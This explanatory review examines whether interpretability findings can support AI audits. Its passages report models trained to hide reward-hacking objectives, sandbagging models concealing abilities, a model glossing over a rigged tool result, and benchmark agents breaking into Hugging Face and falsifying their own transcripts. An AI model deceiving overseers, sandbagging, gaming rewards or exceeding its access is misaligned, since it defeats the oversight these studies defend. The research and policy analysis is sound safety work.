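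Casper and colleagues also give an example of internal evidence that a model doesn't do something. An auditor worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Behavioural tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model cannot flatter in this way. The reasoning is sound, but auditors would rarely get this result, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, if only to follow the conversation. Finding that representation wouldn't show that the model flatters anyone.

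Developers worry that access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest using software that runs an auditor's analyses without releasing the weights, or having auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to the companies' own risk teams'. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that being given a million documents is as useless to them as being given none. Chiodo also fears that auditors who share an office with the staff will stop criticising them.

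### The audit gap

For each law or code, Seth and Sankarapu use their ranking to compare the access that its accepted kind of evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call any shortfall the "audit gap". They mark each law or code green if there is no gap, amber if secure access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that independent evaluators don't yet have at scale.

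They coded 21 instruments this way. Seventeen are national or international rules adopted since 2019, and the other four are comparisons, such as a vetoed Californian bill. Only Singapore's scheme is even partly green. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk are amber, while its high-risk provisions and California's SB 53 are red.

These colours are the two authors' judgements, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. They tested how much the result depends on disputed rows by recoding five amber ones, and still found a gap in at least 17 rows. (Their text counts four red rows, but the table has three.)

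A bigger problem is that the colours do not follow from the definition. The table lists the Council of Europe's AI convention as assuming only behavioural access, which outside evaluators already have, so it should be green, but it is amber. SB 53 is red, although the table lists it as assuming only behavioural testing and documentation. Seth and Sankarapu seem to be comparing the access available with the access that the strongest safety claims would need. They also treat those claims as legal requirements. SB 53 makes developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, a much weaker requirement than proving that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains. They also accept that regulators may have chosen to require a careful process because proof was unattainable, which would make much of the gap deliberate.

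The authors also have a stake in the answer. Both work at the company Lexsi Labs. *Interpretability as Alignment*, a 2025 paper from the company by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, promoted interpretability as the technical basis for a market in AI audits, certification and insurance.

Their idea of "fragile assurance" is more convincing than the coding. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if that kind of evidence couldn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. "Our model has no hidden objective, because our testers found none" is fragile for the second reason. "Our probe found no deception" is fragile for the first if nobody outside the company can run the probe, so claims based on evidence from inside a model can be just as fragile.

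### A proposed pilot and eight requirements

To find out whether internal evidence can do better, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot. A developer states that its model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside ordinary refusal statistics, it supplies three pieces of internal evidence:

- A probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for the refusal. It must score at least 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.
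- A patching experiment that identifies components the refusals depend on. Disabling them must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A before/after-training comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training and was not there earlier.

An outside verifier then reruns all three in a secure computing environment, within a fixed budget such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publishes the outcome even if the results don't reproduce. The authors think probes and smaller patching experiments are now feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not yet feasible on models with more than about 400 billion.

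The pilot would teach overseers a lot about whether outsiders can reproduce this kind of evidence, but it would not test the claim that motivates the paper. Refusal is a behaviour that a tester can observe. The protocol also admits only claims that a verifier can decide on a held-out set of examples, and nobody can write such a set for an unidentified objective.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, sets a higher standard for audits, with eight requirements in four stages. First, experts in the field where the model will be used define the safety property. Technical auditors then locate the relevant circuits and validate them. Next, the findings are translated into the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much the explanation covers. Finally, if the developer corrects a fault, auditors check that the correction lasts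 and has no harmful side effects.

Doctors at a hospital, for instance, might specify that a model's diagnoses must not depend on a patient's insurance. Auditors would look for circuits that link insurance to diagnosis, then tell the doctors what they found and what share of the model's diagnostic behaviour their explanation accounts for.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot find circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate findings faithfully into the experts' terms with a measure of how much of the computation the findings cover. Both failures especially weaken claims that something is absent from a model. If auditors have explained a fifth of the relevant computation and found no link to insurance, the link may be in the other four fifths, and without a coverage figure the doctors wouldn't know how much was left unexplained.

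### The hidden-objectives audit

The best-known evidence that looking inside a model helps is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The flaws were odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

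Seth and Sankarapu call this "the positive case" for internal evidence, and write that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than "the team denied data access". But the teams differed in their access to both the model's internals and its training data. A team with the training data could have succeeded without examining activations, because the developers had trained the model on documents describing its reward model's flaws. To separate the two explanations, a game would need one team with activations but no training data, and another with the training data but only chat access to the model.

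More detail comes from Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, who rebuilt the model from an open one using the same documents. Their account shows that at least three routes could lead to the objective in the original game:

- The training documents described the flaws in words.
- Unusual prompts made the model give itself away. When testers had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed information about the flaws.
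- A sparse autoencoder could reveal relevant features, but the original team had trained theirs on the same documents. Even this route relied partly on training data.

The unusual prompts stopped working once the researchers had trained the rebuilt model to resist questioning. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the documents, still contained a feature that was active whenever the model exploited a flaw. This is the clearest evidence in favour of interpretability, because the information could still be found inside the model after simple behavioural methods had failed. But the researchers knew what to look for. Before this training, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and the researchers say they don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

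AuditBench tests the question on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and do not admit to it. An AI agent investigates each model by chat, with or without one extra tool, and makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool was behavioural and used a second model to write many varied opening passages for the target to continue. On the easiest group of models, internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but even there they did not match the best behavioural tools.

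This doesn't refute the argument about identical records, which concerns models that never show the behaviour during testing. AuditBench's models do show their behaviours in some situations, so a good tester can find them. The agent also sometimes used its tools badly, and a human specialist might learn more from them.

In a third game, fine-tuning proved more useful than interpretability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to investigators at the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI. Some of the models were sandbagging, or hiding abilities, and the others were harmless decoys with odd habits. The investigators classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and deception probes. The probes flagged one real sandbagger but also gave false alarms on the decoys. When the investigators were able to train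 the models, training on a single worked example brought out every sandbagger's hidden abilities. They still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes improved the decoys too.

Fine-tuning requires a form of white-box access but no understanding of what the model computes. Together, the games provide much stronger evidence for the value of deeper access, including training data and permission to train the model, than for reading activations.

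Seth and Sankarapu also cite Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, as a sign that internal evidence is becoming practical. In that audit, a researcher at Anthropic correctly identified three saboteurs among five models by reading transcripts from an automated testing agent. The method was behavioural, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

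### What an empty search is worth

The main objection to the case for internal evidence is that an auditor who searches a model for a hidden objective and finds none is in much the same position as the tester with 10,000 clean results. The objection applies even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the best tools available. The activations come from a finite set of inputs too, and an objective that played no part in those runs may have left no trace in them. The auditor may also lack a probe or feature that corresponds to that objective.

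If two models would act differently in the same situation, with the same software around them, their weights must differ, even if their behavioural records are identical. Internal evidence could therefore in principle settle questions that testing cannot. But present methods may not be able to interpret that difference. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem whether anyone can verify that specific harmful mechanisms are absent. Santos-Grueiro likewise regards it as unsettled whether internal features can distinguish robust alignment from aligned behaviour that only holds in familiar situations.

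Seth and Sankarapu call a version of this the strongest objection to their proposal. They answer that agreement between a probe, a patching result and a before/after-training comparison is more convincing than any one of them. That would be true if the three were independent, but the comparison tracks when the probe's direction or the circuit appeared, so an error in choosing either could carry over to it. They also say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support, which seems the right fallback.

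Until then, the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how often the same search finds a deliberately planted objective. On the AuditBench models trained more strongly not to confess, agents with tools for inspecting the model's internals did between three and four percentage points worse, on average, than agents that could only chat with the model.

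## The case for treating internal findings as leads to be confirmed

Searching a model's internals and finding nothing is weak evidence, but a finding gives an auditor something to check. The more cautious view of internal evidence is therefore that interpretability tools are good for suggesting where to look, but that a finding should reach an overseer only after an independent method has supported it. Similarly, an anonymous tip can justify a police visit but is not enough for a conviction.

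According to Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects interpretability to be able to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Evidence corroborating an internal finding must come from a method that does not share the original method's likely errors. Anthropic applies a version of this rule to its natural language autoencoders (NLAs), trying to corroborate their findings independently before fully trusting them.

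### How an NLA learns to write

Both models in an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer describes one activation in a few short paragraphs, and the activation reconstructor rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the paragraphs must have carried much of the original's information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

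$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer ($AV$) writes about it, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the text. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

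$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned the average for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. At a score of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always returned the average.

Neither formula requires the explanations to be true, or even to be in readable English. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers dealt with this by first training both models on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. It read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce such descriptions from activations, which typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 before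 the main training began. The verbalizer's output therefore reads like an explanation partly because it was trained on another model's examples.

The verbalizer's readable sentences could still contain a private code. To test for one, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the explanations are true. A sentence about a Korean king whom the text never mentions can still help the reconstructor, because it points towards Korean history.

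NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so somebody has to choose which tokens to examine.

### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a user mentioned vodka in an English prompt and got a reply in Russian. A natural guess is that the word "vodka" caused the switch.

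The NLA explanations suggested something else. At tokens before "vodka", they mentioned Russian and described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched for language names in the explanations for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

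Little in the prompts could explain this, so the team suspected the training data. Someone might have translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look in English text for signs of the user's "real" language. The team later found such pairs in the training data.

That last step is the evidence an overseer should rely on. Until then, the account depended heavily on a tool whose output is sometimes fabricated, and nobody can directly check the claim that the model took the user for a Russian. But anyone with access to the training files can open them and see an English prompt beside a Russian answer. The search also tested the hypothesis, because finding no such examples would have counted against it. Retraining the model without those examples, to see whether the switching stopped, would be a stricter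 test of cause. The NLA's output prompted the search for half-translated pairs, which few people would otherwise think to look for.

Other evidence may confirm only part of what an internal finding suggests. In another test, the team gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

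They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. This supports the claim about where 491 came from but has little bearing on whether the model planned to deceive. The evidence for that still comes from the NLA. An overseer who hears that a second method confirmed a finding should ask which part of the finding it confirmed.

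### How far to trust the English

A confabulation is a fluent but false statement that an explanation tool produces about a model or its input. To study confabulations, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. They then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract each checkable claim and compare it with the text.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specifics. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage did not include. Most false claims were at least related to the topic. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens.

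The team tried to catch false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. With more training, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose, so an overseer can't conclude from a high FVE that the explanations are accurate.

All of these results concern claims about the text the model was reading. Overseers will usually care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which cannot be checked against that text. The researchers state that their analysis does not cover claims of this kind. When judging such claims, it is reasonable to trust themes and repetition, but nobody has measured how well this works.

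One way to test a claim about a model's internal state is to change that state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activation at the line break. With this change, the model produced endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

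This worked roughly half the time, and some of the successes were barely coherent. When the team replaced the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change.

A sceptic could also object that adding "mouse" to the activations simply makes the word more likely, but this objection applies less to another experiment. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit had not introduced any odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation reflected something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers report that it appears not to replicate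 on Anthropic's public API, where many outsiders would have to start.

### Checking for evaluation awareness without an answer key

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's internal representation that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model mentioned no such suspicion in its written reasoning. The team couldn't check the NLA's explanations directly, because there is no record of what the model actually represented. Instead, it made changes that should raise or lower evaluation awareness and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

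For each transcript, the team picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. A grading model decided whether the explanation referred to a test, and a single such reference was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the authors graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the grading model. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. It also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations.
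- **Steering.** The researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The flagged share rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results support statements about the direction of a difference, such as "the model showed more signs of awareness on this test than on that one", but not about the absolute level of awareness. The researchers warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

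A flag needs to be confirmed because the method flags a transcript if the NLA mentions a test at any one of 50 sampled tokens, so even rare errors add up. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, independently each time, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, and sampling 500 would flag about 39%. The method can also undercount. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than contained an open statement by the model that it suspected a test, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand usually missed that passage.

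### Whether the leads help an auditor

The original hidden-objectives audit could not separate the value of reading a model's internals from the value of having its training data. Fraser-Taliente's team came closer by giving a version of the same model to an AI auditor that had no access to the training data. The auditor found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

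This is better evidence for reading activations than the original audit provided, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual quirks but not the motive behind them. The researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from internals because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. When the auditor could search only the part of the training data that contained the revealing documents, it did well by searching and the NLA added nothing.

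AuditBench allows a broader comparison because it has 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

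| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
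| Results from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best internal tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and a form of steering derived from prompts that had drawn out confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they produced one very good lead. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one such model, the agent found this bias in one run out of 16 by chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. The internal tool suggested a topic and ordinary questions confirmed the behaviour, which is how a lead should work. Activation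 oracles led the agent to the bias in 14 runs out of 16, and two of the behavioural tools did so in 15.

However, the agent also wasted effort on bad leads, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have. It missed good leads too. When the agent investigated a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

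A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, would probably waste fewer leads. The tools are also changing, and Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that individual neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. However, AuditBench's developers implanted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges by accident.

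### Where the laboratories stand

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, partly because it was disappointed by the progress. The team added that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long reasoning and agents working in complex environments.

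The team now measures progress by "proxy tasks", which have a checkable result and stand in for a larger aim. One example is extracting a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. The team adopted this approach partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving their reconstruction scores without knowing how much a better score mattered. When it turned to practical tasks, it found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features mostly did not perform better on unfamiliar data, although it had predicted they would. It concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For a known target, it recommends building a data set to study it.

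Any overseer can treat an internal finding as a lead, even without technical training, by asking what it predicts and whether anyone has checked that prediction. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it used to refuse.

Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that it would focus on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

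Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

People can doubt such a monitor and still run it, as long as someone investigates its alarms. It would be a mistake for a regulator to treat the number of alarms as the number of offences.

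### When two methods make the same mistake

How much a second method corroborates a finding depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a tool flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. It will flag 40 models correctly and 95 wrongly, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of having a hidden objective. If a second tool has the same error rates but errs independently, about 77% of the models that both tools flag will have one. If the second tool errs on exactly the same models as the first, it will flag the same 135 and the figure will stay at 30%, although a report could still truthfully state that two methods agreed.

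Several of the checks on NLAs fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that started the training, from a prompt that, in the researchers' words, "deliberately leads the witness". Claude models also judged whether the NLA's claims were true, rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, and graded the audits. The NLA starts as a copy of the model it explains. A blind spot common to Claude models could therefore affect every stage, although the researchers checked samples of the grading by hand.

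Repetition across tokens is weaker support still, because it comes from running one tool on neighbouring activations. A probe or a sparse autoencoder gives better support because its weaknesses differ from an NLA's. Both apply simple operations to the activations, so they have less scope to invent details than a language model does, but they may miss information that the model stores in more complicated ways. An NLA might find that information, but it could miss something that the model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. Agreement between an NLA and a probe is therefore some evidence for a finding, even though both read the same activations. The training files in the Russian case were stronger evidence because they did not depend on activations.

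### When behaviour cannot confirm the finding

If overseers accepted only behavioural tests as independent confirmation of an internal finding, they would reject evidence in the cases where they most need it. For example, if a model hides an objective whenever it recognises a test, a correct internal finding about that objective would remain unconfirmed for as long as the model kept passing.

Researchers partly solved this problem for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by using an internal finding to make a behavioural test informative again. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios that Anthropic had built to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that when researchers steered the model away from directions they associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% at some settings and stayed between 0% and 5% at most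 of the others. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is showing that such a change comes from suppressing awareness and not from a side effect of the steering. The random directions help to address this, because they should have had a similar effect if the cause were a general disturbance. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that the model had been scheming. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%.

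The record of a model's behaviour is sometimes unreliable. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. It could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications.

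A rule that always ranked behavioural evidence above internal evidence would have favoured a falsified transcript over an activation reading that contradicted it. Nanda's standard, which Henry quotes, seems better. Under that standard, an internal signal adds value if it "has some signal and is de-correlated" from the other evidence. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals. METR could not query that model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Leads are of little use if nobody can go back to the model to check them, so a developer that expects others to wait for corroboration should at least keep the model available.

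The rule also leaves open who decides when a finding is ready to share with overseers. If overseers see only corroborated findings, a developer can withhold an alarming one by never trying to corroborate it. It would be safer to show overseers serious leads early, clearly labeled as unconfirmed, with an account of what the developer has done to check them. Corroboration would still be required before anyone imposes a fine or makes a public accusation. With early access, an auditor in the Russian case would have learned of the suspicion about the training data before anyone had found the files, and could have asked to see the search for them.

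## The case for setting standards before any regulator relies on the evidence

Some researchers think no regulator should rely on mechanistic evidence until the field has agreed how to produce and check it. As Mahale puts it, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." These researchers argue that if a second competent analyst, given the same model and tools, would report something different, the first analyst's finding reflects the analyst as much as the model.

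### Three papers about one small network

Lan and colleagues begin their case for standards with a dispute that failed this test. It concerned a tiny kind of network whose only job was to combine two shuffles of five items into the one shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 ways to shuffle five items, so researchers could check the network's answers for all 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles.

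Two peer-reviewed papers give different explanations of how the network combines shuffles. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) concluded that it represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) rebuilt the same setup and found almost no trace of matrix multiplication. In their account, each neuron helps check whether the answer belongs to a set of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the first item to fifth place, and enough of these checks leave only one possible answer. They thought most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

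Stander's group also tested their explanation by altering 128 trained networks. Some changes should break the mechanism if their explanation was right, and others should not. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one of the two shuffles cut accuracy from almost 100% to 0%. Reversing the signs for both left it at 100%, as they had predicted.

Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier groups had noticed real properties of individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been working as Stander's group described, and the results still seemed to support that description. So although the causal tests might have refuted the explanation, passing them was only weak evidence for it.

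Wu's group set a harder test. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove a minimum for its accuracy faster than by trying every input. The group couldn't prove a minimum above 0% for any of 100 networks using Stander's account, though they caution that their proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks using their own account, in about a third of the time that trying every input took. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and all 100 are far simpler than any commercial model.

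Inconsistent methods, which Lan and colleagues blame for the confusion, can't fully explain it, because Stander's group had copied the earlier setup exactly. The evidence that the first two teams collected was consistent with both explanations.

### Why several explanations can fit

When two competent analysts disagree, one may have made a mistake. It may also be impossible to tell from the evidence which analyst is right, however much of it they collect, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

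Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could work out XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which method the network used and which parts of the network carried it out.

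Researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons. The researchers also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms scored perfectly on the causal test.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, which still had only five neurons per hidden layer. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so the problem might be less severe in a language model, which learns many tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to demonstrate it.

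An engineer who only wants to predict a model's behaviour does not need a unique explanation. If two circuits both predict that swapping a name in the prompt will change the answer, the engineer can use either. Méloux's group considers this position reasonable, but it is less help to a regulator who has been told that one of the two circuits is *the* reason for the model's behaviour.

Analysts also disagree because their measurements are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a standard circuit search on 100 resampled versions of the same set of prompts. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. The paper tentatively suggests 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*,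 reduced this kind of noise with a search that finds more consistent circuits when the prompts are resampled.

### What 7,561 analyses said about one model

Mahale's study of name completion in GPT-2 small measured what this disagreement does to a regulatory filing. An analyst looking for the circuit behind this behaviour has to make seven choices:

1. how to score the importance of each connection
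2. what to put in place of a component's activations when switching it off
3. which altered prompts to compare with the originals
4. how to measure whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour
5. how good a circuit must be to count
6. how to word the prompts
7. which random seed to use, which determines the sample of prompts

Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. The valid combinations gave 18,480 analyses. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit was good enough to count. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

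A fixed program then turned each circuit into an Annex IV statement. The main version listed the dominant layers (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale did not use a language model to write the statements, because inconsistency in the model's writing would have been impossible to separate from inconsistency in the circuits.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that produce statement $c$, then

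$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Six report "early layers", three report "late layers" and one reports "middle layers". The sum is (6 × 5) + (3 × 2) + (1 × 0) = 36, and $N(N-1)$ is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 60%. A regulator who picked two of the ten analysts at random would get contradictory reports 60% of the time.

Mahale measured a flip rate of 73.2%. With nine different statements, the maximum possible was about 89%. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour depends on early layers and a distributed circuit. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depends on late layers and a sparse circuit.

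Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is fit to file. A regulator chooses a tolerance, $\alpha$, and the most common statement must account for at least $1 - \alpha$ of all the analyses. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% therefore require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The measured share was 41.1%, which is too low for all three.

Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which analyst's settings are correct. But the loosest tolerance, 80%, allows more disagreement than it seems to. If eight of ten analysts agreed and the other two agreed on something else, the statement would pass, yet two analysts picked at random would disagree 36% of the time.

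The rule also lets the developer declare which settings count. In the example with ten analysts, a developer that left out the settings behind the three "late layers" reports would have six matching statements out of seven, or 86%, and would pass. Mahale requires a citation for every option on the list, but this doesn't address missing options. A regulator would have to write the list itself or have someone independent do it.

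### How much of the disagreement is about size

An obvious remedy is to make every analyst do part of the work in the same way. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain.

| What all analysts have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Replacement for switched-off activations | 70.1% |
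| Measure of whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Size matters so much because the circuits varied enormously in size. Three fifths of them had either 10 or 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Two analysts with circuits that different are hardly describing the same object, and they are unlikely to name the same layers. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement.

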